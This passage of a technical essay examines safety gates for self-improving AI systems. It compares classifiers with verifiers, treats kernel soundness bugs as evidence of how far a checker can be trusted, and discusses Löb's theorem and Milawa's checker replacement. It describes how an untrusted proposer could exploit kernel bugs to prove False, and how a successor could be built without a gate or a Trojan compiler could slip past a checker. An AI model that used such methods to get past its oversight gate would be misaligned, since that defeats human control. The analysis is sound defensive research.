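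The gate's false acceptance rate, δ, is the share of unsafe changes that it accepts. Its true positive rate, TPR, is the share of safe changes that it accepts. Scrivens requires two things of an endless series of steps:

- The sum of the false acceptance rates is finite, so the total risk is limited.
- The sum of the true positive rates is infinite, so the system never stops improving.

A classifier is a gate that judges a change from measured features. If safe and unsafe changes overlap in those features, a classifier can't accept some of the safe ones without also risking some of the unsafe ones. Scrivens shows that at each step

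TPR ≤ C × δ^β,

where β is less than 1 and C depends on how far apart the two groups are. If δ falls in proportion to 1/n^p at step n, for some p greater than 1, the first sum is finite. Under a further condition on the overlap, the second sum is finite too, so the improvements run out. Scrivens acknowledges an exception for risks that fall more slowly, such as 1/(n ln² n), where the best possible classifier may meet both requirements.

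The paper also gives a limit for a run of a million steps. If a classifier's false acceptance rates add up to 1 over the run, and safe and unsafe changes differ by one standard deviation, its rates of accepting safe changes can add up to only about 87. For a verifier that accepts half of all safe changes, those rates add up to 500,000.

A verification gate accepts a change only if it has a proof that the change is safe. Scrivens calls a gate sound if every change it accepts is safe, and concludes that a sound gate's false acceptance rate is zero "by construction, not by learning". This follows directly from the definition, but whether a particular gate is sound depends on premises like the six above.

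Scrivens's main example starts with a version of the system that is known to be safe. Its safety margin, m, is the closest that it comes to an obstacle in a fixed set of scenarios. L is a number such that changing the parameters by a distance x never moves the system's path by more than L × x. The gate accepts a new version if its parameters are less than m/L away from those of the starting version. The path then moves by less than m, so it can't reach an obstacle.

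Scrivens (2026), in *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, tried this on a simulated robot whose 240-parameter controller steers it around three obstacles. The margin was 0.326 and L was 44.57, which gave a radius of about 0.0073. All 200 random changes tested within this radius were safe. The gate took about 0.01 milliseconds to check a change, whereas a full simulation took 410. On the same kind of controller, all eighteen classifiers that Scrivens tested failed to meet the two requirements.

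The proof assumes that the starting version is safe, that its margin is positive, that L is large enough and that the scenarios stay the same. These conditions closely resemble the frozen checker's premises. The value of L and the simulated physics act as axioms about the world. The set of scenarios is part of the specification, so a version that hits an obstacle on a route outside the set still counts as safe. When the gate rejects a change, the current version keeps running, so that version's safety takes the place of a harmless fallback.

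The guarantee also assumes that the code calculates distances correctly and that every change to the system is a change to these parameters. A system that acquires a new tool or rewrites the software around its neural network can behave differently without changing any parameter, so the gate would have nothing to measure.

The radius in Scrivens's experiments depends heavily on L. Scrivens estimated L at 44.57, which is 2.5 times the largest effect seen in 300 trial changes. Analytical bounds for controllers of the same size were 112 in one case and 141 in another, and with the same margin, either would cut the radius to less than half. Scrivens claims unconditional zero error only for systems with up to 17,408 parameters, where such bounds are available.

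For larger systems, the zero depends on an estimate of L. In a test on GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, Scrivens allowed changes to 147,456 parameters and multiplied the estimated L by five for safety. All 50 sampled changes within the radius were safe, and the true positive rate was 0.352. But 92 of 100 changes outside the radius were also safe, so the sample is not a very demanding test of the gate.

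One experiment did produce errors. Scrivens trained a simulated robot arm among obstacles five times with different random seeds, moving the centre of the safe region as the arm improved. In one run, the gate accepted 6 unsafe changes in 400 checks. If the proof is correct, one of its conditions must have failed in that run, and the estimated L is an obvious candidate. Scrivens also acknowledges not having analysed adversarial changes. A valid proof covers every change within the radius, whoever proposes it, but an estimate from random samples gives much less protection against a proposer that searches for exceptions.

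The specification matters just as much. In the GPT-2 test, "safe" meant that the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice its original value. A model could therefore pass even if it gave fluent instructions for a crime.

Scrivens then trained Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with 7.6 billion parameters, using a set of hostile prompts as the full safety test. With 10 prompts, the model passed all 42 tests during training and was safe at the end. In a second run with 50 prompts, it failed 20 of 49 tests and was not safe at the end. These were separate runs, so the second doesn't prove that the first model was unsafe. But "no violations" in the first run evidently meant little more than that the model had passed ten prompts. The gate let through a similar share of changes without a full test in both runs (79% and 75.5%), so Scrivens concludes that it works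 with any safety test, which would include a bad one.

Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) found a similar dependence in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, their survey of 1,250 papers. They reserve "verifier" for evaluators with soundness guarantees, and call the evaluator the bottleneck that recurs in every kind of self-improvement. They note that their classification takes a system's objective as given and doesn't record whether it is still the right one. A soundness guarantee has the same limit, since it ensures only that what the gate accepts meets the criterion the designers wrote down.

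The comparison between 87 and 500,000 also counts accepted changes but ignores their size. The robot's gate accepted about half of all changes when their typical size was 0.00033 per parameter. At 0.01, about thirty times larger, it would have accepted fewer than one in a million. Scrivens proposes taking many small steps and verifying the system again after each series. This worked in several experiments, but it requires a new safety margin and a new value of L each time.

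Scrivens considers the objection that a conditional zero is no more certain than a classifier's small error rate. Scrivens replies that a classifier's errors are unavoidable when safe and unsafe changes overlap, whereas the verifier depends on a claim about L that people can test and improve. This difference is real and affects how risk builds up. A classifier with a constant error rate adds a new risk at every step, while a verifier that relies on the same doubtful premise throughout carries a single risk. If that premise is false, though, no step is guaranteed to be safe.

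### One shared flaw or many separate ones

The same contrast applies to checkers. Suppose a system will go through 50 generations, and any given checker has a 1% chance of a flaw that lets unsafe actions through. These numbers are invented for illustration.

If all 50 generations share one frozen checker, there is a 1% chance that anything goes wrong, in which case they all have the flaw. The expected number of flawed generations is 0.01 × 50 = 0.5.

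Suppose that each generation gets a new checker and the flaws are independent. The chance that all 50 checkers are free of flaws is 0.99^50, or about 60.5%, so the chance of at least one flawed checker is about 39.5%. The expected number of generations with a flawed checker is 50 × 0.01, which is again 0.5.

The average number of affected generations is the same either way. The shared checker will probably never fail, but if it does, there is no unaffected generation to notice or repair the damage. With separate checkers, some failure is quite likely, but it will probably affect only one or two generations, and the chance that five or more have a flaw is about 1 in 7,000. If people can recover from a bad generation or two but not from fifty, separate checkers look better.

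This assumes that a failure in one generation does not harm the next. That may well be wrong in a chain of successors, because an unsafe action could be to build a successor with no gate. Later checkers would then make no difference, however good they were.

If one failure spoils every later generation, the shared checker's figures stay the same, because its flaw already affects all 50. With separate checkers, generation k is sound only if the first k checkers are all sound. The expected number of spoiled generations is therefore the sum of 1 − 0.99^k for k from 1 to 50, which is about 10.9.

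| | One shared checker | A new checker each time |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of any failure | 1% | 39.5% |
| Expected failures if each affects one generation | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Expected failures if each spoils all later generations | 0.5 | 10.9 |
| Chance that generation 50 is spoiled, if failures spread | 1% | 39.5% |

When failures spread in this way, freezing the checker is much safer on these numbers, and its advantage grows with the length of the chain. Over 500 generations, the chance of a failure is still 1% with one checker, but more than 99% with a new one each time. To keep the risk at 1% over 50 generations, each new checker could have only about a 0.02% chance of a flaw. That would be hard to achieve, because the designers would have to divide their effort among fifty checkers instead of putting it all into one.

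The calculation also treats the flaws as completely independent, which is realistic for only some of the premises. Different teams may well make different programming mistakes, but if they all use the same theory and specification, they will share any errors in those. For example, fifty independently written checkers for the drug pump would all accept 6 mg every 2 hours.

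## How well a checker's code and logic can be vouched for

That calculation used a 1% chance of a flaw only as an illustration. Nobody can measure the real figure for a checker that doesn't exist yet, but people have relied on proof checkers for decades, and the developers of several of them publish records of their mistakes. These records are evidence about the first two premises, that the checker's code works and that the logic and mathematics in T are sound.

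The checkers are part of proof assistants, programs that help people write formal proofs and then check them. Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq) use type theory, a logic in which a proof is data that a program can examine. The HOL family, which includes HOL Light, HOL4 and Isabelle/HOL, uses higher-order logic, an older and simpler logic.

### Small kernels

Most of a proof assistant's code searches for proofs, stores libraries or helps the user. Only one part, the kernel, decides whether a proof is valid, and every proof has to pass through it.

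HOL Light uses a data type to ensure that only its kernel can create theorems. The kernel defines a type called thm, for theorems, and a short list of functions that produce values of that type. Almost all of them apply a rule of inference or add a definition. A program that searches for proofs can call these functions in any order, but the programming language stops it from creating a theorem any other way. The kernel is only a few hundred lines long.

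In Lean and Rocq, other parts of the system build a complete proof and pass it to the kernel. Users can also give the same proof to a second checker that someone else wrote.

In both designs, a mistake in the search for a proof can waste an attempt but can't turn a false statement into a theorem. For example, Lean's release notes (2026) for version 4.33.0 describe a bug in grind, one of Lean's automatic proof-finding tools. Grind could treat two ways of writing the same string of bits as different values. In one case it built a proof on that mistake, but the kernel rejected the proof.

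The kernel can't protect people from other software that misreports what the kernel has checked. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, shows a nonsensical proof of the theorem that Lean 4.33.1 displayed as checked. The company's engineers found the fault while trying out a new method of code review with GPT-5.6, an OpenAI language model. The fault was in a function outside the kernel that cuts pieces out of strings, and it affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. A gate has a similar weak point in the drivers that carry out the actions it accepts.

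### The record of soundness bugs

A soundness bug makes a kernel accept a proof of something false. People who find one usually demonstrate it by proving False, a statement that stands for a contradiction. Every other statement follows from False, so a proposer that could prove it could also prove S(b) for every action b. A single bug in an obscure part of the kernel can therefore let any action through the gate.

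Coq's developers keep a list, *critical-bugs.md*, of the critical bugs found since version 8.0. By version 8.20, it contained 49 fixed bugs and 6 unfixed ones. Not all of them lead to a proof of False; some only crash the program or leave a warning out of a report. The largest group, 19 of the 49, was in the code that checks whether two expressions have the same value. This code has to be fast, so the developers have added compilers and special machine arithmetic to it, and each addition has brought new bugs.

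One of these bugs affected data types with more than 256 alternatives. Suppose a user defines a type with one alternative for each of 300 commands. Coq's virtual machine, which speeds up calculations inside proofs, could confuse two of them. The user could then prove that two different commands were the same, and from that prove False. The error resembles that of the four-bit checker, which adds 10 and 14 and gets 8. The bug had been in Coq since version 8.1, and the developers fixed it in March 2015.

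Another bug in Coq's kernel lasted thirteen years. Type theories arrange types in levels, called universes, so that no type can contain itself and produce a form of Russell's paradox. The kernel has to record which levels must lie above which others, but a feature the developers added in May 2006 lost track of some of these conditions. Barras found one such case, which the developers repaired in 2011. Gilbert later found a more general form of the problem, and several developers wrote exploits for versions 8.4 to 8.9. The general repair came in August 2019 but missed a variant, which Gilbert fixed in November. Coq's separate checking program, coqchk, also accepted the exploit.

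Newer versions have had similar problems, many of them with recursive functions, which call themselves. Rocq allows such a function only if each call works on a smaller piece of the input, so that the calls eventually stop. The kernel's guard checker enforces this rule. The changelog for Rocq 9.1, released in September 2025, lists three fixes to the guard checker for faults that made the system inconsistent.

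Red Hat (2026) describes another fault, which affected functions that call one another. The guard checker looked for each function's calls to itself but ignored some of the calls between functions. A user could therefore define a number n by a calculation that never ends and prove that n = n + 1, which implies 0 = 1. According to VulnCheck's *Rocq Prover 8.20 before 9.2.0 Guard Checker Accepts Non-Terminating Fixpoint*, the fault was present from version 8.20 until 9.2.0, which came out in March 2026.

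That release did not fix everything. VulnCheck's *Rocq Prover through 9.2.0 Guard Checker Trusts Corrupted Recursive Tree After Transport* describes another hole in the guard checker, still present in 9.2.0. Red Hat also reports a fault in a setting that lets users turn off the universe checks inside one module. After the module ended, Rocq showed the checks as back on, but the kernel continued without them, which made it possible to prove False.

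### Lean in the summer of 2026

Lean's developers fixed a series of kernel bugs in the summer of 2026, several of which people had found while working with AI systems. On 22 July, Lean's release notes (2026) for version 4.32.1 credited Patrick Hulin with finding a soundness bug with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker could exploit it only by running a hostile program in the same process as the kernel, and such a program already had simpler ways to cheat. The bug did not affect Comparator, the tool Lean's developers recommend for checking possibly dishonest proofs.

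A few days later, a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture revealed a more serious bug. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually leads to 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd. Nobody has proved or disproved it. Ramana Kumar published the formal "disproof", produced with AI assistance, on 25 July, and Lean's kernel accepted it.

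Excerpts posted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* give the developers' account of what happened. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported it, and the developers had a fix an hour later. The fault concerned parameters that appear in a type's definition but are not used in its data. In some nested definitions, the kernel dropped these parameters without checking them, so it missed an invalid expression placed there. Lean's front end, which normally prepares definitions for the kernel, would have caught the expression, but an attacker could bypass the front end.

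Lean's release notes (2026) for version 4.32.2 warn that this bug could be exploited even when comparator was used. Looking for suspicious axioms would not have helped either, because the resulting proof of False uses none, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-72844*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database.

More fixes followed in version 4.33.0 on 10 August. Then, on 14 September, Lean's release notes (2026) for version 4.34.0 described three more routes to a proof of False, all of which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had reported after using the company's internal models:

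- The kernel's test of whether two expressions are equal is cautious, and sometimes fails to recognise a true equality. To save time, the kernel also combined its earlier answers. If A had matched B and B had matched C, it accepted that A matched C, even where the direct test would have failed. Its verdict therefore depended on the order of the questions, and a carefully designed input could turn this into a contradiction.
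- A function that tests whether an expression is a proposition answered "no" when it should have rejected the expression as malformed. This answer switched off a later safety check.
- Lean's runtime, the code that manages memory while Lean is running, keeps a 32-bit count of the references to each object. An attacker could make the count overflow, and on a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory could then corrupt the kernel's data and obtain a proof of False.

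All three attacks need deliberately constructed input. The developers point out that the attacks matter to people who check proofs from an untrusted source, not to someone who only compiles their own work. Coq's list similarly rates many bugs as unlikely to occur by chance. This is reassuring for mathematicians, whose mistakes are honest, but a gate must handle an untrusted proposer that may be very good at finding such inputs. Many years of ordinary use are therefore much weaker evidence for a gate than for a mathematical library.

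### Second checkers

Lean has independent checkers, including nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in another programming language. Nanoda did not have the bug behind the Collatz disproof, but an older version accepted the disproof because of an unrelated bug. Jeremy Chen had reported that bug and the developers had fixed it a week before the report about Lean's kernel. The disproof placed an expression that exploited nanoda's bug where Lean's kernel did not check. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence, but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda.

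The attack needed a separate bug in each program, so the second checker made it harder. But an attacker who finds a bug in each checker may be able to exploit both in a single proof. Two checkers with independent flaws also give less protection against input designed to exploit those flaws than against chance mistakes.

Sometimes both programs have the same bug. Nanoda accepted the false proof that exploited the test for propositions. A third checker, Lean4Lean, probably did not have that bug, but it had the one behind the Collatz disproof, because its author had ported that part of the code from Lean's kernel.

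### The HOL family

HOL Light has a good reputation. The cryptographer Bernstein (2026) mentions in passing, in a short online post, that it has survived unusually intense audits. The post doesn't describe the audits, but the claim fits what we would expect of a very small kernel with a simple logic and none of the fast calculation code that has caused Coq so much trouble.

Isabelle, another member of the family, has done less well. Kunčar and Popescu showed in *A Consistent Foundation for Isabelle/HOL* (2015) that it had accepted a circular definition. The example declares a constant c without giving its value, and defines a type whose members are True and c. It then defines c as the statement "this type has more than one member". If c is true, the type contains only True, so c is false. If c is false, the type contains both True and False, so c is true. The fault was in Isabelle's rules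 for adding definitions, not in its rules of inference. Its test for circular definitions had missed a circle that ran through a type.

### What freezing would have preserved

Developers can repair a kernel quickly, as Lean's did after the Collatz disproof, but nobody inside a chain with a frozen checker can repair that checker. Lean 4.33.0 was released in August, after the developers had fixed a group of soundness bugs. If designers had frozen that version on its release, every later generation would have kept the three holes that Lean's developers closed five weeks later.

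Designers could wait to freeze the checker until people and AI systems stop finding such bugs. AI systems may make this more practical, because they seem to find in weeks what people had missed for years, and designers could pay for a very thorough search. But the proposers in later generations may be much better at searching than the systems that tested the checker. A proof that the kernel has no such bugs would be better evidence than a search that found none.

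### Verified kernels

Kumar, Arthan and colleagues, in *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*, give such a proof for a version of the HOL Light kernel. They extend earlier work by John Harrison, which did not cover the rules for adding definitions. They carried out the proof in HOL4 and joined several results:

1. They described the meaning of higher-order logic in terms of sets, so that each type stands for a non-empty set and each sentence is true or false.
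2. They proved that every rule of inference leads from true sentences to true sentences, and that the rules for definitions can't introduce a contradiction.
3. They wrote the kernel's functions, following HOL Light's own code closely, and proved that the functions produce only theorems that the rules allow.
4. They translated these functions automatically into CakeML, a programming language with a precise mathematical definition. The translator also produced a proof that the translation was correct.

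Together these show that each of the kernel's functions finishes when run on proper input, and that any theorem it returns is valid. The proof covers all such inputs, including ones that testers would be unlikely to try.

The theorem depends on one added assumption. In an earlier version of the work, Kumar, Arthan and colleagues, in *HOL with Definitions*, explain that their soundness theorems assume the existence of a model, a collection of sets that satisfies the axioms they need. Write M for "there is such a model, and it contains an infinite set". What HOL4 proves has the form

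M → everything the kernel accepts is valid.

If higher-order logic is consistent, it can't prove M, the assumption that it has a model, because it would then prove its own consistency. The theorem needs this assumption because any claim about what is "true in every model" holds trivially if there are no models. A kernel could then follow its rules perfectly and still prove 0 = 1.

Kumar and colleagues could prove almost everything in M except that an infinite set exists. Their model represents sets as whole numbers. The number m is a member of n if digit m of n in binary, counting from 0 on the right, is 1. So 0 is the empty set, and 5, which is 101 in binary, is the set that contains 0 and 2. The subsets of 3, which is 11 in binary, are 0, 1, 2 and 3, so its power set is 1111 in binary, or 15. These sets satisfy all the required axioms except infinity, since a whole number has only finitely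 many 1s in binary. So higher-order logic can prove the consistency of a version of itself without the axiom of infinity. Kumar and colleagues regard this as fairly convincing evidence that they described the logic's meaning correctly.

HOL4 itself has no proof of correctness, so a bug in it could in principle have let a faulty proof about HOL Light pass. But the two programs have different code and somewhat different rules. A bug in the HOL Light kernel could have survived only if HOL4 had accepted a faulty proof at the point where that bug mattered.

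### Rocq and Lean

The MetaCoq project, now called MetaRocq, has formalised most of Rocq's type theory in Rocq. In *Coq Coq Correct!* (2020), Sozeau and colleagues proved that a type checker for a large part of the theory accepts only what the theory's rules allow. They added one assumption, normalisation, which means that every calculation with a well-formed expression ends. Normalisation implies that the theory is consistent, so Rocq can't prove normalisation for a theory as strong as its own.

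They also assumed a guard checker with certain properties instead of proving a particular one correct. Rocq's developers have recently fixed many faults in this component. It is hard to verify partly because people disagree about what it should accept, so there is no settled rule to prove the code against.

The project has also run into the danger of using a system to verify itself. MetaRocq's *v1.4 9.0.1* release notes include a repair to a proof that had used a hole in Rocq's guard checker. Rocq had accepted part of the argument for its own correctness because of a bug. The contributors found another proof, so the mistake did no lasting harm, but nobody would have known to look for one if the hole had remained undiscovered.

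Lean4Lean, a complete checker for Lean written in Lean, is at an earlier stage. Carneiro (2024) introduced it and reported that it was fast enough to check Lean's main mathematical library. Because it is written in Lean, Carneiro can use Lean to prove theorems about it, but the paper gave only the first steps of a proof that it is correct. That proof matters because writing a checker in Lean doesn't make it correct, as the bug that Lean4Lean inherited from Lean's kernel shows. Even a finished proof would need an added assumption to establish that Lean's logic is consistent. Carneiro's earlier argument for consistency used ZFC plus axioms about very large sets called inaccessible cardinals.

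### Compilers and hardware

A proof about a kernel's source code does not cover the compiler that turns it into machine code. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, gave the classic statement of this problem in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. Suppose an attacker alters a compiler in two ways:

1. When it compiles the login program, it adds a secret password.
2. When it compiles a new version of the compiler, it adds both of these alterations.

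The attacker builds the altered compiler once and then restores the original source code. People can read the source of the login program and the compiler and find nothing wrong, but the compiled compiler still contains both alterations and passes them on to every compiler built with it. Thompson concluded that no amount of inspecting source code protects people who run code they did not write.

The attacker could target a proof checker instead of the login program, and make it accept any text that contains a certain phrase. If each generation of AI rebuilt the frozen checker from the same clean source, the alteration would pass from one generation to the next. Designers who want to freeze a checker therefore have to freeze its machine code as well as its source.

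A proof about the machine code itself removes this difficulty. *Candle* (2025) presents a clone of HOL Light with a single theorem that covers everything from the logic to the machine code that runs. According to the theorem, every fact the program exports is valid in higher-order logic. Candle also contains the compiler it uses, CakeML's, which the theorem covers too. A tampered compiler elsewhere does not matter if the designers run exactly the code the theorem describes.

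Lean has recently had several faults at these lower levels. Besides the overflowing reference count, the developers found that versions before 6.3.0 of GMP, a widely used arithmetic library, could make Lean accept false results. kirancodes.me's *Who watches the watchers* describes another fault in Lean's runtime. If a program asks to read the largest number of bytes that the machine can express, the runtime's calculation of the space needed overflows, and it sets aside only 23 bytes. The data can then overwrite adjacent memory. A 156-byte ZIP file could trigger the fault, which affected every version of Lean 4 up to April 2026. No theorem about the program's source code would have ruled it out, because such theorems assume that the runtime behaves correctly.

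The checker also depends on the processor that runs it. A proof about machine code must assume a description of what each instruction does, and a real chip may differ from that description because of a design error, wear or a stray particle that flips a bit. Thompson noted that an attacker could also hide an alteration in hardware, where it would be very hard to find. The designers can run the checker on several processors of different makes and require the same result from each. This makes an undetected fault much less likely but cannot rule one out.

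### Evidence about the logic

For a small kernel, the evidence that the code follows the rules of the logic can be nearly complete. A machine-checked proof can cover every input down to the machine code, leaving doubt only about the hardware and the program that checked the proof. Evidence that the rules never lead to a falsehood has to come from a stronger theory or from long experience, because the logic can't prove this about itself.

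A proof in ZFC that higher-order logic (HOL) is consistent requires trusting ZFC, a stronger theory, just as ZFC's proof that Peano arithmetic is sound does. If HOL contained a contradiction, ZFC would too, and HOL's consistency would still be provable in ZFC. The proof is mainly useful for catching mistakes by the logic's designers, such as a badly stated rule for definitions, because it reduces an unfamiliar system to sets, which mathematicians know well. A 2015 result on reasoning within HOL about HOL's own proofs also needs a stronger assumption about sets.

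Long use can also fail to reveal a flaw. Coq's list includes a case in which the code was not really at fault. One of its libraries assumed propositional extensionality, the principle that two statements are equal if each implies the other. Most mathematicians would find this natural, but it led to a contradiction when combined with Coq's rule for recursive functions, which was slightly too permissive. The library had been inconsistent since version 6.1, from the 1990s, and the developers repaired the rule only in October 2014. Many people used the library in the meantime without noticing, because ordinary proofs never combined the principle and the rule in a way that produced the contradiction.

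This favours old, simple theories that many people have studied from different directions. Kumar and colleagues needed only Zermelo's original axioms of set theory to give a meaning to higher-order logic, without the stronger axiom of replacement that ZFC adds. Lean and Rocq have richer logics. Their rules for recursion and universes are newer and harder to state, and account for many of the bugs above. Designers who had to freeze a checker today would have the best evidence for something like Candle. But the gate would then reject any safe action whose proof needs more than higher-order logic, as with the bell that Peano arithmetic can't prove will stay silent.

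## Replacing the checker with one that proves the same theorems

Designers who froze a checker like Candle might later want to change its code but not its logic. Formal proofs made only of elementary steps can fill gigabytes, and a better program might check them in minutes instead of hours. The mildest upgrade replaces the code but keeps the theory T and the specification S. This relaxes the freeze a little, but T can often prove that the new code is acceptable.

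### What the system has to prove

Write New(A) for "the new checker accepts some text as a proof of A". The equivalence condition is that, for every sentence A,

New(A) → □A.

In words, whenever the new checker accepts a sentence A, T proves A. This condition is about a program and the existence of proofs, not about whether A is true, so T can prove it the way it proves other facts about code.

Suppose the old checker has these two rules, among others:

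- For any sentence X, a proof may include the line ¬X ∨ X.
- From X ∨ Y and ¬X ∨ Z, a proof may go on to Y ∨ Z. Logicians call this rule "cut".

The new checker keeps both rules and adds a shortcut that goes from A ∨ B to B ∨ A in one step. The old checker needs three lines for the same result:

1. A ∨ B (already proved)
2. ¬A ∨ A (first rule)
3. B ∨ A (cut, from 1 and 2)

To justify the shortcut, the proposer writes a small function that takes any proof of A ∨ B and adds the two missing lines. The proposer then proves in T that the old checker accepts whatever this function produces. So for every proof that uses the shortcut, there is a longer proof that doesn't, and nobody has to write it out.

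A checker that accepts nothing also meets the equivalence condition. A system that installed it could then take only its fallback action and could never approve a better checker. The designers can prevent this by also requiring the new checker to accept every proof that the old one accepts. This is easy because the new program can keep the old rules alongside the new ones. The two checkers then accept exactly the same theorems.

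### The same proof under the two criteria

Under the split criterion, the system can reuse the three-line argument for installing a new proposer, changing only the second line. The text that the new checker accepts may not be a proof in T, but by the equivalence condition, whenever the new checker accepts C(c) for a later action c, T proves C(c). The inward clause requires only this, so the system may install the new checker.

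Under the unified criterion, the system has to show that every later action c will be safe. The equivalence condition takes it from "the new checker accepts S(c)" to □S(c), and it still has to get from □S(c) to S(c). Written out, trusting a new checker in advance takes two steps:

New(A) → □A → A.

T can often prove the first, but Löb's theorem prevents it from proving the second, whether or not the system replaces its checker.

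Fallenstein and Soares give an example that involves even less change. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine can rewrite its own code, including the part that searches for proofs. In their example, the fallback for one such machine, G1, is to turn itself into G2, a Gödel machine with the same proof searcher. The alternative is to become G2′, whose proof searcher is very slightly different.

G1 must prove that G2′ will get at least as much utility as G2. The natural argument is that G2′ will carry out a rewrite only if its searcher has shown the rewrite to be useful. That argument works only if the theorems that G2′ proves are true, which G1 cannot prove in general.

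A new searcher that finds the same proofs in half the time makes little difference. G2′ would make each rewrite sooner than G2, but that is an advantage only if the rewrite is good. Under the split criterion, G1 could approve the new searcher immediately, because a searcher only proposes proofs and can't affect which ones are valid.

Recent self-improving systems mostly avoid the question by testing changes instead of proving things about them. *System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes several systems that rewrite their own code and keep the versions that do well in tests, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, named after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. The paper's own system can change its training data, its weights and the software around the model, but its "sealed evaluator" lies outside all three. This resembles a frozen checker, with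 test results in place of proofs. Löb's theorem doesn't affect such a system, but good test results are much weaker evidence than proofs about what a later version will do.

### A schema and a rule

With the old checker, the machine acts on a particular proof p, and T proves Proof(p, A) → A for each particular p. With a new checker that accepts shortcuts, the machine has only a text x that stands in for a proof. T can verify by computation that the new checker accepts x, so the equivalence condition gives □A. The machine then acts as if A held, although nobody has produced a proof of A in T.

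That last move follows a rule:

once T has proved □A, assert A.

The rule that lets T infer A from □A is much weaker than the soundness schema, □A → A, though the two look similar. T may use the schema inside an argument that only supposes A to be provable. The proof of Löb's theorem does this when it supposes that L is provable, derives □A and then uses the schema to conclude A. The rule applies only after T has proved □A outright, so T can't use it in that argument.

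For the same reason, the rule doesn't fix the unified criterion. The parent knows that if its successor does b, then □S(b) holds. But the successor hasn't yet chosen an action, so the parent has not proved □S(b) for any particular b and can't apply the rule.

Logicians use "reflection" for principles by which a theory relies on facts about its own proofs. *Metatheory and Reflection in Theorem Proving* (Harrison, 1995) distinguishes logical reflection from computational reflection principles, which "do not extend the power of the logic" and only make deductions more efficient. An upgrade under the equivalence condition is meant to be of the computational kind.

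Whether the rule adds theorems depends on T. The sentence □A means that a search through all the proofs in T, which stops only when it finds a proof of A, halts. Suppose that whenever T proves that a computation halts, it does halt. Then if T proves □A, the search finds a proof of A in T, so the rule adds no theorems.

Consistency alone is not enough. Let U be the false but consistent theory from the heater example, Peano arithmetic plus the axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent". Because U includes all of Peano arithmetic, U proves that U is inconsistent, and hence that U proves every sentence. So U proves the equivalence condition for any program, including one that accepts every text.

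A frozen checker for U would never let the register machine write 3 and 5, because U is consistent and doesn't prove that 3 × 5 = 12. A system that used U and allowed upgrades could install the program that accepts everything, and then write 3 and 5. The designers have already ruled out U by assuming that the mathematics in T is sound. But a system with replaceable checkers needs that assumption even for simple arithmetic, whereas a frozen checker with correct code needs only a consistent theory.

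If the rule is harmless for T, T cannot prove that it is. To do so, T would have to prove □□A → □A for every A. By Löb's theorem, applied to the sentence □A, T would then prove □A. When A is 0 = 1, T would prove its own inconsistency, a false halting statement if T is consistent. The system can still follow the rule, just as it acts on proofs in T without holding that T is sound.

### Milawa

The theorem prover Milawa already replaces its own checker in this way. Davis (2009) presented it in *A Self-Verifying Theorem Prover* as an answer to whether anyone could establish in advance that a useful theorem prover is sound. Milawa is modelled on an older prover, ACL2. It starts with a simple checker, Level 1, that accepts only the most elementary steps, and then replaces its checker ten times.

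Davis and Myreen (2015), in *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, explain the mechanism. Milawa's kernel is 1,700 lines of code in the programming language Lisp, and the first 800 define the Level 1 checker. A command called "switch" installs a new checker, which must be a function that a user has defined in Milawa's own logic. The kernel refuses the command unless the user has already proved a "fidelity claim" about that function. Roughly, the claim is:

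for every text x, if the new checker accepts x, then there is a proof p with the same conclusion that Level 1 accepts.

This is the equivalence condition, with Level 1 taking the place of the theory. So *Milawa*, Moore's summary of Davis's work, explains "sound" as "faithful to a trusted proof checker".

The current checker has to accept the proof of each fidelity claim. Level 1 accepts the proof about Level 2, Level 2 accepts the proof about Level 3, and so on up to Level 11. Each claim compares the new checker with Level 1, not with the checker just before it, so the standard stays the same however long the chain becomes, and no level needs a stronger theory than the last.

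Level 2 adds 26 shortcuts, including the step from A ∨ B to B ∨ A. For each one, Davis wrote a function that builds the full elementary proof, and proved that the function's output is well formed, has the right conclusion and passes Level 1. A more complicated function can call simpler ones, and the proof that it works can use what Davis had already proved about them. By Level 11, one step of a "proof" can be an entire sequence of automatic proof-finding methods.

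The gain is large. At each level, Davis and Myreen built the same moderately difficult proof about the part of Milawa that evaluates expressions. The sizes in this table are in millions of conses, the pairs from which Lisp builds its data.

| Level | What it adds | Size of the proof (millions of conses) | Time to check (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Elementary steps only | Not completed | Not completed |
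| 2 | Basic rules for "and", "or" and "not" | 8,289 | 31,451 |
| 3 | Rules for equality and basic functions | 4,310 | 5,323 |
| 4 | Groundwork for handling lists of alternatives (clauses) | 1,117 | 2,816 |
| 5 | Records of which expressions are known to be equivalent | 1,049 | 3,120 |
| 6 | The core method for splitting a problem into cases | 426 | 2,737 |
| 7 | Full case splitting, with simplification | 222 | 1,874 |
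| 8 | Records of the main steps in rewriting an expression | 171 | 1,430 |
| 9 | Rewriting by rules that always apply | 129 | 440 |
| 10 | Rewriting by rules with conditions | 58 | 457 |
| 11 | All the remaining methods | 27 | 163 |

The attempt at Level 1 failed after using more than 25 gigabytes of memory. The check took almost nine hours at Level 2 and under three minutes at Level 11.

Davis could not have gone straight from Level 1 to Level 11, because the proof of the fidelity claim would have been far too long. Even the proof about Level 2, written in elementary steps, takes up 1.7 gigabytes and includes 4,188 theorems. Davis and Myreen recall seriously doubting early in the project that they could produce it. Each level makes the proof of the next claim short enough to produce. A chain of AI systems might likewise have to install several modest checkers before it could justify an ambitious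 one.

Davis planned these proofs in ACL2 and then built them with an interface that deliberately lets users skip proofs and add any axiom. Neither program has to be reliable, because a proof counts only if the kernel accepts it. In the terms used for AI systems, both are part of the proposer.

The fidelity claim covers what a checker accepts, which leaves two gaps that Milawa's design has to close:

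- The claim is about a function in the logic, but what runs is a compiled program. Milawa therefore gives each function in the logic a matching program, and stops users from redefining the kernel's functions.
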